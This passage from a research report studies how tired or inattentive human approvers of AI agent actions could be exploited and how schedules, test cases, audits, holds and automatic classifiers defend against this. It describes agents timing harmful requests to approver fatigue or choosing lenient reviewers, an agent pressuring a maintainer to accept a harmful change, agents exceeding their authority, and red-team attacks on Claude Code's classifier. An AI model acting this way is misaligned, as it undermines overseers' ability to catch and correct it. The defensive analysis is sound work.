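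| Habit learned in training | Later than similar harmless requests | No change |
| Response to the approver | Follows signs of inattention | Fewer harmful requests until attention falls again |

Changing the approver can test whether an agent chooses its moment only if the agent can notice the change. Even a clear shift in the agent's timing would not prove intent, because training on approvals could also teach an agent to react to signs that an approver is tired. It would still show that the agent's timing depends on the approver, which is enough reason to withhold those signs from the agent.

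Mitchell and colleagues propose a related check, style-fatigue covariance analysis, which tracks whether an agent's output becomes more confident, easier to skim, or longer and denser as the user shows more signs of fatigue. A consistent association could mean that the agent is adapting to weak oversight or encouraging it. The proposal is new and untested, and the association could have other causes. Long sessions give an agent more to summarise, and dense output may itself tire the user. Changing approvers at random would help here too, because the new approver would be less tired while the session continued. An organisation could use the same analysis to check whether requests become riskier as fatigue increases.

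This kind of monitoring also records how attentive employees are. Mitchell and colleagues warn that employers could use these records to judge performance, and that people may start trying to score well, for example by leaving a prompt open longer without reading it.

### No documented case so far

No public report appears to document an AI agent timing its requests to an approver's inattention. The closest known case is the AISI test, in which Mythos 5 pressed the maintainer of a software project to accept a harmful change. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) says the incident caused no real-world harm. The case shows that an agent can try to influence a human approver in pursuit of a task, but the published description gives no sign that the agent chose a moment when the maintainer was inattentive.

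The threat is arguably speculative. Many agents handle time poorly, and if approvers miss most dangerous commands even at the start of a session, an agent has little need to wait until they tire. If an automatic check reviews actions first, the agent's actions may never reach a tired person.

Few people would have noticed if an agent had timed its harmful requests, because each one would look like any other request. The pattern appears only in records of many requests that someone has checked for harm. Few of the developers surveyed by Wu and colleagues kept or audited such records. Tests with simulated tools and no approver who gets tired cannot reveal the behaviour either.

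The lack of known cases is more reassuring if someone would probably have found and reported one. Suppose a person thinks there is a 20% chance that some deployed agents already time their requests. If such behaviour had an 80% chance of becoming public by now, the lack of reports should lower that estimate to about 5%. If it had only a 10% chance, the estimate should fall only to about 18%. The 10% chance seems closer to the truth, because people have done so little to look for this behaviour.

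Timing that an agent learns from approvals deserves more concern than timing it plans deliberately, because learning it requires neither a hidden aim nor any understanding of the approver. It is also easier to investigate, since a developer who trains on approvals already has successive versions of the agent and could compare when each makes doubtful requests.

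## Trials of work schedules, random audits and test cases

An agent gains from timing, whether planned or learned, only if approvers check less well at some times than at others. Organisations can try to prevent these weak periods with better schedules, test approvers during them, or recheck decisions afterwards. Airports and hospitals have tried versions of these measures, but mostly to counter tiredness and the tendency to miss rare targets, not an adversary who picks the moment. Their trials usually report average detection, which can understate or overstate how well a measure works when approvers are weakest.

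### Two readers in opposite orders

In English breast screening, two readers examine each woman's mammograms. They normally go through a batch in the same order, so if their attention fades, it fades for the same women. In *Effect of Using the Same vs Different Order for Second Readings*, Taylor-Phillips, Wallis and colleagues (2016) tested whether screening finds more cancers when the second reader goes through the batch in reverse order.

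Staggering sessions could also work for approvals. Suppose two approvers judge independently, either can block a command, and each refuses 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and 5% late, as Anthropic's testers did. If they start together, they block 31% of dangerous commands early and 10% late. If one is always early in a session while the other is late, they block 21% throughout. Staggering barely changes the average block rate, from 20% to 21%, but it doubles the lowest rate, from 10% to 21%.

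In the trial, software at 46 screening centres randomly assigned 37,688 batches, covering 1.19 million women, to be read by two readers in either the same order or opposite orders. In about half of the same-order batches, both readers worked in reverse, so a reader working in reverse could not tell which group the batch was in.

Screening found cancer in 0.88% of women in the opposite-order group and 0.87% in the same-order group. The researchers had designed the trial to detect one extra cancer per 2,000 women, or 0.05 percentage points, and the 95% confidence interval (−0.02 to +0.04 points) excludes a gain that large. If reading in opposite orders had made the two readers less accurate at different times, they should also have disagreed more often, but the disagreement rates were 3.43% and 3.48%, respectively. Reversing the order made no difference even for the first and last five women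 in a batch, where the two readers' attention should have differed most.

The likely reason is that the readers' cancer detection stayed level as they worked through a batch, so there was no weak period for a second reader to cover. Batches took only about 20 to 30 minutes, which may be too short for a decline. In 30 of the centres the second reader could look up the first reader's decision, which might have hidden an effect, but the other 16 centres had the same result. The trial is therefore weak evidence against staggering approvers whose hit rate does fall, but it is a good reason to check whether the hit rate falls before paying for a second approver.

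### Breaks and time limits at airports

Under *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2015/1998*, people who screen cabin baggage by X-ray should normally review images for no more than 20 minutes at a time, then stop for at least 10. An airport security expert cited in *Time on task and task load in visual inspection* (Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, 2023) believes this limit came from laboratory research on vigilance, not from studies of baggage screening.

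Buser, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2020) tested the 20-minute limit in *Why stop after 20 minutes?* with 71 professional screeners, who examined X-ray images for an hour in a simulated task. One group took a ten-minute break after every 20 minutes and the other worked straight through. Detection did not fall in either group. Breaks made no difference to detection, but the screeners who took them reported less distress. Buser and colleagues also describe an experiment in which novices did equally well with ten-minute breaks, five-minute breaks or breaks whenever they liked.

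In a four-month field study at an international airport, 22 screeners were randomly assigned to work for up to 60 minutes at a time and 19 others to work for about 20. The first group caught 85.5% of the fictional threats that software added to the images, and the second caught 85.7%. But when images arrived quickly, the first group's hit rate fell during a session. For a typical screener at midday under a high load, the study's model implies a fall from about 87% at one standard deviation below the average time on task to 81% at one standard deviation above it.

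High load affected only 15% of images, so the fall barely changed the average. An adversary who could recognise a long, busy session could wait for one and face the lower figure every time. The study may also understate the problem, because screeners could stop when they felt tired, and their sessions averaged 35 minutes.

An earlier study by Meuter and Lacherez, summarised by Buser and colleagues, found a similar pattern in sessions of up to 30 minutes. When screeners handled more than 5.4 images a minute, their hit rate dropped from 94% to 92% after 20 minutes and to 87% after 30. At a slower pace, it held steady. If the hit rate fell evenly between those points, stopping at 20 minutes would raise the average under heavy load by about one percentage point and the lowest rate by five. Shorter shifts can therefore help more against an adversary who waits for the weakest moment than the change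 in the average suggests.

These results support limits based on workload as well as time. Even a busy coding agent may send fewer than two prompts a minute, well below the pace at which screeners got worse. A strict 20-minute limit would probably do little for someone approving one agent's requests, but a central team reviewing requests from many agents could receive them much faster.

Deciding which hours to protect also requires local evidence. CASRA's *Science & Security Issue 33* (2025), a newsletter from a Swiss research centre that also sells screener training, summarises a study of nearly four million responses from 1,437 screeners at a European airport. Hit rates did not differ significantly between shifts that started after midnight, in the early morning and at a normal morning hour, and they followed no daily rhythm. False alarms rose slightly, by about 2% on night shifts and 3%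 on early morning shifts. Screeners' speed varied with the time of day.

Sleep research would have predicted more misses at night than there were. Screeners who cope badly with night work may have avoided those shifts, and regular test images with feedback may have kept the others alert. Whatever the reason, an airport that had moved its best screeners to the night shift would have gained little at night and weakened its day shifts.

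### Rotas that an agent could learn

Mitchell and colleagues recommend rotating the people who oversee AI agents, and Yu and colleagues suggest rotation so that no one reviews too large a share of agents' code. Neither paper tests the idea, and the benefit depends on how the rota works.

Suppose each approver refuses 84% of harmful requests in the first 20 minutes on duty and 70% in the next 20, and all approvers change over at the same fixed times. The average refusal rate is 77%, but an agent that knows the timetable can wait for the second half of a shift, when the rate is only 70%. If two approvers are on duty with shifts offset by 20 minutes, and each request goes to one of them at random, the chance of refusal is 77% at every moment. The average is the same and neither approver works harder, but the agent no longer gains by waiting. Changing over every 20 minutes would raise the refusal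 rate to 84% throughout, provided that enough rested approvers are available.

Random assignment also guards against an agent that chooses who reviews its request rather than when. In the airport field study, differences between screeners explained 5.5 times as much of the variation in hit rates as time on task, workload, time of day and the date combined. If approvers differ as much, an agent that learns who is lenient gains more than one that learns when people are tired. An agent should therefore be unable to see who will handle its request, or to withdraw the request if it finds out.

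Rotation may do less against habits that build up over months. Yu and colleagues looked at people who had reviewed code from at least two AI agents. Their approval rates rose by 9.4 percentage points for Codex, 9.8 for Copilot and 8.7 for Devin. The rate for Cursor fell by 10.3 points, but that figure is based on only ten reviewers. If reviewers carry a more lenient habit from one agent to another, moving them between agents will not undo it. Having them review human-written code for a while might, since approvals of human code in the same projects did not rise. The numbers are too small to settle this, and some knowledge of the project is lost with each change of reviewer.

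### Fictional threats in real luggage

Researchers have long tried adding artificial signals to keep observers alert. Gawron lists several measures that reduced the vigilance decrement in applied research, including feedback on misses and false alarms, occasional sample signals to refresh the observer's memory, and false signals. Gawron compares false signals to crying wolf because they can mislead the operator about the system's state. In a 1979 experiment with a simulated radar display, irrelevant signals made people much slower to detect real ones.

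Artificial signals were originally meant to stimulate bored observers, but watching for rare events turned out to be hard mental work. The signals may still help by making harmful cases seem less rare and by giving observers feedback.

Airports test X-ray screeners with threat image projection, software that adds a stored picture of a gun, knife or bomb to between 1% and 4% of the X-ray images of real bags. Hofer and Schwaninger explain in *Using threat image projection data for assessing individual screener performance* that the screener sees a message after catching or missing a fictional threat, and after raising an alarm when the software had added nothing.

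*Measuring and Maintaining Performance in X-ray Baggage Inspection at Security Checkpoints* (Buser, 2023) compares screeners' results on 1.2 million projected threats, which are fictional threats shown in X-ray images, with results from 1,194 covert tests at one airport over four years. In a covert test, someone tries to carry a prohibited item through the checkpoint. Screeners who caught more projected threats were also more likely to catch the real items. Overall, screeners caught 79.5% of the covert items, a lower rate than for projected threats, so results on projected threats were useful for ranking screeners but overestimated how often they caught real items.

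This correlation does not show that projecting threats makes anyone better at finding real ones, because skilled screeners would do well on both measures even if they learned nothing from the projections. A direct test would compare checkpoints or periods with and without projections, using the same covert tests in each.

### More suspicion, not better judgement

The main evidence that test cases change behaviour comes from experiments that vary how common targets are. In the hour-long simulation, each screener did one session in which an eighth of the bags contained a threat and another in which half did. Buser reports that screeners caught more threats when they were common and also raised more false alarms. Sensitivity stayed the same, so the screeners had become more willing to reject a bag without getting better at recognising threats.

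The researchers had told the screeners how common threats would be, but the full effect appeared only after the first 20 minutes, once the screeners had experienced that rate. Telling approvers that a queue contains test cases may therefore have less effect than having them review some.

A change in the criterion can still prevent a lot of harm, but it also leads to more refusals of harmless requests. The approver in the signal detection examples has d′ = 2 and treats approving a harmful request as 100 times as bad as refusing a harmless one. When 1 request in 1,000 is harmful, that approver's best criterion catches 44% of harmful requests. Adding nine test cases per 1,000 requests raises the share that deserve refusal to about 1 in 100. If the approver treats test cases as seriously as real ones, the hit rate rises to 84%, but refusals of harmless requests rise from about 16 per 1,000 to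 about 160. At the stated stakes, the added refusals outweigh the harm prevented on average, but the trade makes more sense when an adversary is likely to concentrate harmful requests.

Short bursts of practice may burden approvers less than a constant stream of tests. Wolfe and colleagues (2007) gave volunteers brief training in which targets were common and feedback was complete. The volunteers then kept a better criterion for reporting targets through periods with rare targets and no feedback. An approver could do a burst like this before a shift or a suspected weak hour. A burst at the same time every day would be as predictable as a fixed rota, so an agent could wait for its effect to fade. It is unclear how long the effect would last for an approver who sees a couple of prompts a minute.

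An organisation that wants to know whether its test cases improve judgement can easily misread d′ if the two curves differ in spread. In X-ray images, suspicion varies more for bags with threats, and Sterchi, Hättenschwiler and Schwaninger (2019), in *Detection measures for visual inspection of X-ray images of passenger baggage*, cite evidence that a different measure works better:

dₐ = √(2 ÷ (1 + s²)) × [z(H) − s × z(F)]

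Here s is the spread of suspicion for harmless items divided by the spread for harmful ones, and it is about 0.6 in baggage screening. Suppose the same ratio holds at an approval gate. An approver refuses 66% of harmful requests and 2.3% of harmless ones, then 84% and 16% after the organisation adds test cases. dₐ is 1.9 both times, because only the approver's threshold for refusing has moved. The usual d′ falls from 2.4 to 2.0, which would wrongly suggest that the test cases had damaged the approver's judgement.

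### Test cases that people recognise

A test case is useful only if it resembles a real one. For *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022), 51 screeners rated 600 projected threats from their own airport. After adjustment for how the images were chosen, 34% looked unrealistic in some way. Some threats seemed to pass through a solid object, such as the heel of a shoe, or lay at an odd angle to the items around them. Others were in places where no attacker would hide them, such as a gun on top of a small purse. These problems affected 65% of the threats projected onto loose items in a tray but only 8% of those projected into bags.

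In a later paper, *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening*, Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2025) measured how much these flaws helped screeners. They showed 83 screeners the same images with and without the threats, mixed in with many ordinary ones. Threats were easier to spot when they sat at odd angles, but not when they seemed to pass through other objects. Correcting the angles would raise the miss rate for an affected image by about 6.5 percentage points, and the airport's overall miss rate from 11.7% to 12.8%. The overall difference is small, probably because many of the flawed images were easy anyway.

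The problem could be worse for approval requests, because fake text is easy to spot. A command that names a folder the project does not have, or deletes something unrelated to the task, will look like a test to anyone who knows the work. Suppose an approver recognises a third of the test cases and always refuses those, but refuses only half of the others. The measured hit rate is 67%, but the approver would refuse only 50% of real harmful requests. The approver may also start looking for signs of a test instead of signs of harm. They have more reason to do so if a poor score has consequences, as it does at many European airports, where screeners below a minimum hit rate must take extra training.

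Repeating test images also makes it harder to tell screeners apart. At the airport that Buser studied, screeners' hit rates on projected threats rose over four years, and the differences between screeners shrank. Ranking screeners with a reliability of 0.7, a common minimum for rough comparisons, took 92 projections per screener in the first half-year and 205 in the eighth. Buser suggests regularly replacing part of the image library, for example a tenth each year, so that screeners do not learn the pictures.

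Anthropic's tester experiment avoided some of these problems by replacing a genuine prompt with its dangerous command. A company could use the same method in real work if it wrote each test to fit the project and told the user the result immediately, but it should hide the result from the agent. Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment suggests that people become more suspicious after a visible mistake and relax after a success, so an agent that could see test results would learn when the approver was wary.

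### The arithmetic of random audits

Random audits do not depend on the approver's attention, because someone else carries them out later. Suppose an organisation audits 10% of actions and an audit catches 80% of the harmful ones it examines. The chance of catching any one harmful action is 0.10 × 0.80, or 8%. The chance of catching at least one of n independent harmful actions is

1 − (1 − 0.08)ⁿ

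The chance that an audit catches at least one harmful action is 34% for five actions and 81% for twenty. On average, an agent would take between 11 and 12 harmful actions before an audit caught one.

Audits therefore suit harm that builds up through repetition or that people can reverse. An audit can find a series of small unauthorised transfers, or a hidden flaw in code before release. It gives little protection against an agent that needs to succeed only once, for example by publishing a customer database, because the chance of detection is then 8% rather than 81%, and detection comes after the damage.

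The figure of 81% also assumes that each audit has an independent chance of success. If an agent repeats one kind of harm, auditors who fail to recognise it once will probably fail every time. Suppose the 80% means that auditors always recognise four in five kinds of harm and never recognise the rest. The chance of catching at least one of twenty actions of a single, randomly chosen kind is then 0.80 × (1 − 0.90²⁰), or 70%. More audits by the same people cannot raise this chance above 80%, so adding an auditor with different skills may help more.

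Harmful actions are rare for auditors too, so auditors may not keep catching 80% of them. If 1 in 1,000 approved actions is harmful and an organisation audits 20 actions a day, an auditor will see a harmful one about every 50 days. The organisation can slip test cases into the audit queue for the same reasons as at the approval gate. Audits are also a slow way to find the hours when approvers miss more harmful actions, and test cases provide that evidence much sooner.

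### Unpredictable audits, and more of them at weak hours

Auditing every tenth action covers 10% of the queue, as does auditing a random 10%. The two methods work equally well against an agent that cannot count. But an agent that knows the pattern can put its harmful actions in the other nine places, where they will not be audited. Air in the United States is dirtier on days without pollution monitoring, which suggests the same weakness.

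Audits have an advantage over checks made at the time because the organisation can draw its sample after the agent has acted. This leaves the agent no sign of a check to watch for, provided it cannot predict the draw or alter the records. However, drawing the sample too late gives the agent time to do more harm. If it makes one harmful change a day and auditors work only on Fridays, it may make four more changes after one they could have caught on Monday.

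An organisation can audit some hours more heavily than others. Suppose the gate detects 60% of harmful requests in 20 strong hours and 10% in four weak ones. People approve ten actions every hour, and the organisation can do 24 audits a day. An audit of a harmful action has an 80% chance of catching it. The table counts a harmful request as detected if the approver refuses it or an audit finds it later.

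| Audit plan | Share audited, strong hours | Share audited, weak hours | Detection, strong hours | Detection, weak hours | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No audits | 0% | 0% | 60% | 10% | 51.7% |
| Even sample | 10% | 10% | 63.2% | 17.2% | 55.5% |
| More at weak hours | 5% | 35% | 61.6% | 35.2% | 57.2% |
| Weak hours only | 0% | 60% | 60% | 53.2% | 58.9% |

Auditing more at weak hours raises both average and worst-moment detection, because approvers make most of their mistakes then. It can also change whether an attack is worthwhile. Suppose the adversary gains 1 from an approved harmful action, keeps that gain even if an audit later finds the action, and loses 4 whenever anyone detects it. The expected payoff of an attack in the weak hours is then +0.21 with an even sample and −0.51 with the 35% sample.

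Auditing only the weak hours looks best in the table, but it depends on knowing which hours are weak. The airport study of night shifts is a reason not to assume this. If approvers became careless at another time of day, those audits would miss it. Auditing a small sample from every hour guards against this. An organisation that samples unevenly also needs to correct for it when estimating how much harm gets through. In the third plan, each harmful action found in the weak hours represents about three others like it, and each one found in the strong hours represents twenty.

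Detection by audit is also less useful than refusal, because it comes after the action has run. In the weak hours-only plan, audits account for 43 of the 53 percentage points of detection. For irreversible actions, worst-moment detection stays at the gate's 10% under any audit plan.

### Tests and audits in an approval queue

A company with many approvers can combine these measures more easily than a single user can, because it can stagger shifts, assign requests at random and pool test results by hour. The main constraint is the number of tests. An approver who sees 100 prompts a day, 3% of them tests, takes 33 working days to complete 100 tests, which is about the number needed to rank airport screeners roughly. That pace is far too slow to map one person's weak hours. Twenty such approvers would complete 60 tests a day, enough to compare hours across the team within a week or two, but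 not to find one person who is careless after lunch.

A lone user has no colleague to hand over to, so schedules can offer only breaks. The software that displays the prompts can still insert test cases. Extra prompts may make the user less attentive, so when a routine action can safely wait, it is better to replace its prompt with a test case than to add one. A lone user is also a poor auditor of decisions they made an hour earlier. Someone else in the organisation, or the user on another day, is more likely to notice what they missed.

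Yu and colleagues propose another kind of audit for code review, which would flag long runs of approvals by one reviewer for someone else to inspect. They do not test it, and how well it works will depend on how often a careful reviewer approves. In the last tenth of the reviews they studied, people approved 42% of agents' code. If decisions were independent, a reviewer with that approval rate would approve all ten pieces in only about one of every 5,000 sets of ten, so such a run is worth inspecting, though it doesn't prove carelessness. Reviewers vary widely, and five of the 400 in the study approved everything, perhaps because they saw only good code.

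A long run of approvals at a permission prompt is weak evidence of carelessness. A careful reviewer who refuses 3% of prompts still has a 22% chance of approving any given 50 in a row, so flagging every run of 50 would give auditors too many ordinary sessions to check. A fixed limit is also easy to avoid. A reviewer can refuse something harmless at number 49 to restart the count, and an agent that counts approvals can act before the limit if auditors inspect only what comes after it. Drawing the audit sample from the whole run is safer, with a chance of selection that rises gradually as the run gets longer.

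A single test case can provide more evidence of whether an approver reads the prompts than the long run of approvals around it. If a careful approver refuses 3% of ordinary prompts and 84% of test cases, then someone who approves everything unread is 4.6 times as likely as the careful approver to approve 50 ordinary prompts in a row, and 6.3 times as likely to approve a single test case. If the approver refuses the test case, the auditors know the approver read at least that prompt, and they can review someone else's run instead.

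## Limits, delays and automatic checks on approval requests

Designers can send people fewer approval requests, require more than a click to approve one, postpone decisions until someone rested is on duty, or let software make most of the decisions. These measures change the flow of requests, which better schedules, test cases and audits leave mostly as it is. Hospitals, banks and login systems already use versions of these measures.

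### Fewer requests for each approver

Doctors' software interrupts them with alerts and reminders, which they can act on or override. Overriding an alert is like allowing an agent's command, because the person carries on despite the warning. *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue* (Ancker, Edwards and colleagues, 2017) analysed about 1.27 million reminders, such as prompts to offer a vaccine, that 112 primary care clinicians in and around New York received over three and a half years. A typical clinician acted on about a fifth of them. That rate fell by 30% for each additional reminder a clinician received per visit (95% confidence interval 18% to 40%).

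If the extra reminders cause that fall, the number acted on per visit would peak at about three reminders, and six would lead to roughly 30% fewer actions than three. Turan's model of a tiring reviewer has a similar peak, but these figures come from clinicians at work. They compare different clinicians, so they don't show that the same clinician pays less attention to the fifth reminder in a visit than to the first. Clinicians who get more reminders may also have patients with more complicated problems.

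Ancker and colleagues found that clinicians with more patients or visits were no less likely to act on reminders. But they counted patients and visits by the year, so their result is weak evidence about how clinicians respond to reminders on a busy afternoon.

Repeats are the best candidates for removal. About a quarter of a typical clinician's reminders had already appeared for the same patient that year, and clinicians with more repeats acted on fewer reminders. After overriding a reminder once, clinicians overrode 88% of its repeats. For drug alerts, the figure was 99.9%. *Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice* (2025) also found more overrides with each additional alert and suggests suppressing some repeats for about a year.

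Removing repeated requests is riskier at an approval gate, because the same command can have a different effect if someone has changed the script it runs. A remembered approval should therefore apply only if the command and the contents it acts on are unchanged.

It is less clear that people read the remaining alerts more carefully. Ancker and colleagues cite a hospital where pharmacists' override rate fell from 93% to 86% after the hospital retired irrelevant alerts. If the retired alerts had made up half of the total, and pharmacists had overridden every one, the rate would have fallen to 86% with no change in attention. In *Physicians’ Perspectives on Prescription Alerts* (2025), 55% of physicians admitted dismissing alerts unread, but removing about 13,000 non-critical alerts a month did not significantly change prescribing. The removed alerts evidently did little good, which is a reason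 to remove them even if attention to the others stays the same.

Limiting how many requests each agent can send does not protect an approver who handles several agents. If one person approves requests from ten agents and each agent may send five an hour, the approver can receive 50 an hour without any agent exceeding its limit. A limit of 20 an hour for the approver prevents this, but a single busy agent could use the whole allowance. An organisation needs both limits, and it should count requests from any helper agents against the agent that started them.

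### What happens to requests over the limit

A limit on approval requests is dangerous if requests above it go through automatically. Suppose an approver checks the first 20 requests in an hour and refuses 60% of harmful ones. If the 21st request passes unchecked, the chance of catching a harmful one falls from 60% to zero, and an agent can bring this about whenever it likes by sending 20 harmless requests first. If the 21st request has to wait, sending those 20 mostly delays the agent's own work.

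Clinical alerts often let work continue without a response. *Monitoring the Implementation of Tobacco Cessation Support Tools* (2023) suggests showing a reminder about helping patients stop smoking at most two or three times per visit, then letting the visit continue. This is reasonable for advice, because no adversary is trying to exhaust the reminders and the doctor can raise the subject another day. An approval gate, however, is supposed to prevent an action, so a lack of response must not count as approval.

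Some systems already follow this rule. Login systems that send prompts to a phone typically wait between 30 seconds and a few minutes for an answer, then deny the login. Anthropic's Claude Code stops instead of letting the next action through if its automatic check has blocked too many actions and it is running without a user to ask.

Holding excess requests for later only works if approvers can eventually catch up. If agents send 60 requests a day and the limit is 50, the backlog grows by ten a day and reaches 100 after two working weeks. Someone will then be tempted to raise the limit or approve the backlog in bulk. Refusing the excess requests avoids a backlog but loses legitimate work. A limit therefore needs to be combined with narrower permissions or automatic checks that reduce the number of requests.

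### Approvals that take more than a tap

Intruders who send repeated login prompts benefit because approving one takes little effort. Weinert (2022), in *Defend your users from MFA fatigue attacks*, reports Microsoft studies in which about 1% of users accepted a simple approval request on the first try. At that rate, an intruder who had the passwords of 100 employees and sent each of them one prompt would have about a 63% chance of getting at least one approval.

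The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) recommends number matching, in which the login screen shows a number that the user has to type into the phone app to approve the login. As CISA's *Implementing Number Matching in MFA Applications* (2022) explains, someone who did not start the login cannot see the number, so sending them more prompts achieves nothing. The time of day makes no difference. However, CISA treats number matching as an interim measure for organisations that cannot yet adopt phishing-resistant login methods.

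According to Weinert, number matching combined with details of the login's location and the app involved "eliminated" these attacks in studies of live customer environments. Microsoft sells the product and Weinert gives no figures, but a large effect is plausible because the user normally doesn't have the number needed to approve an attacker's login by mistake. ITPro's *Microsoft Authenticator mandates number matching to counter MFA fatigue attacks* reports that Microsoft later made number matching compulsory for push notifications in its app.

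A weaker version, in which people compare two codes and tap "approve" if they match, works much less well. It is meant to stop an intruder who logs in just after the user does, when the user is expecting a prompt. Jubur, Saxena and Reegu tested it on 65 people, mostly students, in *Usability and Security Analysis of the Compare-and-Confirm Method* (2025). Participants approved about 97% of genuine logins but also about half of the fraudulent ones. In an earlier experiment with plain approval prompts, people caught 31% of attacks, so comparing codes may have helped somewhat, although the two experiments used different participants.

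Participants probably often tapped without comparing the two short codes, since anyone who compares them can see whether they differ. They took about eight seconds on both genuine and fraudulent logins. Jubur and colleagues suggest making users type or select the code.

Number matching would not transfer directly to AI agents. It works for logins because only the person logging in can see the number. A user who started an agent could see the number beside every request, harmful or harmless, so typing it would prove only that the user was there. A better test would depend on what the action does. Before an agent deletes a database, for example, the harness could require the user to type the database's name or pick it from a list. The harness should write the question, because an agent could describe its own action misleadingly.

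Nobody appears to have tested such questions against harmful requests from AI agents. People may also learn to copy a name as automatically as they click a button. At eight seconds each, 50 confirmations would take almost seven minutes, so it makes sense to reserve them for the few actions that could do serious damage.

CISA's advice to investigate denied prompts is easier to apply to AI agents. A denied login prompt suggests that someone else has the user's password, and Weinert recommends automatically requiring a new password after suspicious attempts. A refused request from an agent could trigger a review of its session or a temporary loss of permissions. A misaligned agent would then have something to lose from a refusal, which would help deter it. But if every refusal set off a long investigation, approvers would be more reluctant to refuse.

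### Holding requests for a rested approver

In the earlier example, a gate detects 60% of harmful requests during 20 hours of the day and 10% during the other four. If the organisation holds every request made in the four weak hours until that period ends, the gate detects 60% of harmful requests whenever they are made. An adversary who gains 1 from an undetected request and loses 4 from a detected one can then expect to lose 2 by asking at any hour. Without the hold, the adversary could expect to gain 0.5 by asking in a weak hour. If requests arrive evenly, held ones wait two hours on average and four at most.

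The held requests can create a new weak period when they all arrive at once. At ten requests an hour, 40 are waiting when the strong hours begin. An approver who rushes through them may miss more of the harmful ones. An approver who handles 15 an hour needs eight hours to clear the backlog, because ten new requests still arrive each hour. If the approver works in order of arrival, no request waits longer than four hours, but requests made just after the weak hours now wait up to two hours and 40 minutes.

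Holding only irreversible actions delays far fewer requests. If one request in ten is for an irreversible action, only four requests are waiting when the strong hours begin. The harness should classify actions as reversible or irreversible. It should also check that the files involved have not changed during the wait, since a deletion that was safe at two in the morning may not be safe at six.

Whether a hold is worthwhile depends on the prevalence of harmful requests (π), the cost of approving one (M) and the cost of delaying a request (D). Detection rises from 10% to 60%, so the hold pays when

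π × (0.60 − 0.10) × M > D

When 1 in 1,000 requests is harmful, delaying a request is worthwhile only if approving a harmful one would do more than 2,000 times as much harm as the delay. If an adversary concentrates harmful requests in the hours when approvers are least reliable, and 1 in 100 requests in those hours is harmful, the threshold falls to 200 times. Deleting customer records could easily do that much harm, but renaming a file would not.

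Brazil's central bank uses limits and delays against criminals who time their attacks. Since October 2021, it has limited payments between individuals at night to 1,000 reais, then about $180. The Rio Times reported that the aim was to curb nighttime kidnappings and robberies. Customers can ask for a higher limit, but according to The Rio Times' *Brazil's Central Bank limits Pix options to setting night time period*, banks must wait at least 24 hours before applying the change. A robber therefore cannot make a victim raise the limit on the spot. Similarly, a user who wants to switch off a hold on an AI agent's actions at midnight should have to wait until the next day.

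Payment Expert's *Brazil combats crypto fraud with 24-hour delay* (2026) reports that, from January 2027, Brazil will also require crypto companies to wait 24 hours after a customer deposits money before sending transfers above $10,000 abroad or to a wallet that the customer controls. Central Banking's *Central Bank of Brazil delays crypto transfers to fight fraud* adds that such transfers make stolen money hard to recover. These rules are precedents for holding irreversible actions, but they aren't evidence of how much harm a hold prevents. A delay helps only if someone uses it to check the action, so a hold on an AI agent's request should end with a person's decision, never with automatic approval.

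### Second approvers and emergencies

An organisation that cannot delay a request can ask a second person to review it. The table shows the chance of detecting a harmful request made in the weak hours if two approvers judge it independently and either can refuse it.

| Arrangement in the weak hours | Detection | Longest wait |
|---|---|---|
| One tired approver | 10% | None |
| Two tired approvers | 19% | None |
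| One tired approver and one rested colleague elsewhere | 64% | None |
| Hold for one rested approver | 60% | 4 hours |
| Hold for two rested approvers | 84% | 4 hours |

Adding a tired colleague helps far less than finding a rested one. A colleague in another time zone gives about the same protection as a hold, without the delay, but this takes a second person's time.

The figures also assume that neither person relaxes because the other is checking. If sharing the job lowered each rested approver's detection rate from 60% to 37%, the pair would catch no more than one approver working alone would. Approvers should decide before seeing each other's answers, and the organisation can use test cases to find out whether either has become less careful.

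Emergencies are the hardest problem for holds. An agent that discovers an attack on a company's servers at four in the morning may need to act within minutes. But if any request marked "urgent" skips the hold, an adversary will mark its request urgent. Detection at the worst moment then falls back to 10%, however well the gate works for other requests.

An organisation can decide in advance which reversible emergency actions an agent may take without a hold, such as pausing a service or disconnecting a machine. For irreversible actions, the software can wake the person on call and also ask a rested colleague for approval. Evidence of the emergency should come from a separate monitoring system, not from the agent. Someone should audit every use of the emergency route the next day, which is feasible only if emergencies are rare.

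### How Claude Code's automatic check decides

Software can also make most approval decisions, so that few depend on a person's alertness. In Claude Code's auto mode, some actions need no individual check, including reading files and editing files inside the project. Anthropic's classifier judges most of the others, such as shell commands and web requests. It works in two stages. The first gives a quick yes or no and leans towards blocking. If it flags an action, the second reasons about the case before deciding.

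The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's commands, but not the agent's explanations or the results of its commands. The agent's explanations therefore cannot influence the classifier's decisions, and instructions planted in a web page do not reach the classifier directly. A separate program scans incoming content for such instructions and warns the agent about them.

Anthropic tested the classifier in March 2026 on 10,000 real actions, 52 real cases in which an agent had exceeded its authority, and 1,000 synthetic attempts to leak data.

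| Version | Harmless actions blocked | Overeager actions missed | Synthetic leaks missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The second stage makes the classifier better at distinguishing overeager actions from harmless ones, raising d′ from about 2.9 to 3.6. It also makes the classifier less ready to flag actions, raising the criterion from about −0.1 to 0.8, so more overeager actions are missed. Anthropic accepts more misses to get far fewer interruptions. Because there were only 52 cases, the true miss rate for overeager actions could plausibly be from 9% to 30%.

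Apollo Research, an AI safety company, later spent two weeks inserting synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions. Anthropic used the successful attacks to strengthen the classifier, mainly by giving it more information about the environment it protects. Apollo then tested the new version on attacks that Anthropic had never seen. It caught about half of the attacks the old version had missed, but missed about 2% of those the old version had caught. Across both sets of attacks, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%.

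The 7% comes from attacks that Apollo designed to expose weaknesses, so it is not an estimate for ordinary use. These attacks are probably harder to catch than most dangerous commands. But Anthropic had studied some of them while improving the classifier, which makes the figure look better than it would in a test on new attacks alone.

After repeated blocks, auto mode returns to manual approval. This stops an agent from trying to get past the classifier indefinitely, but it moves the decision to someone who may be tired, in a session that has already gone wrong. A user who knows about the blocks may be more suspicious than Anthropic's testers, who approved most of the dangerous commands. The program could show the user each blocked action and why it was blocked. Pausing an overnight session until morning would be safer.

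### Mistakes that a classifier repeats

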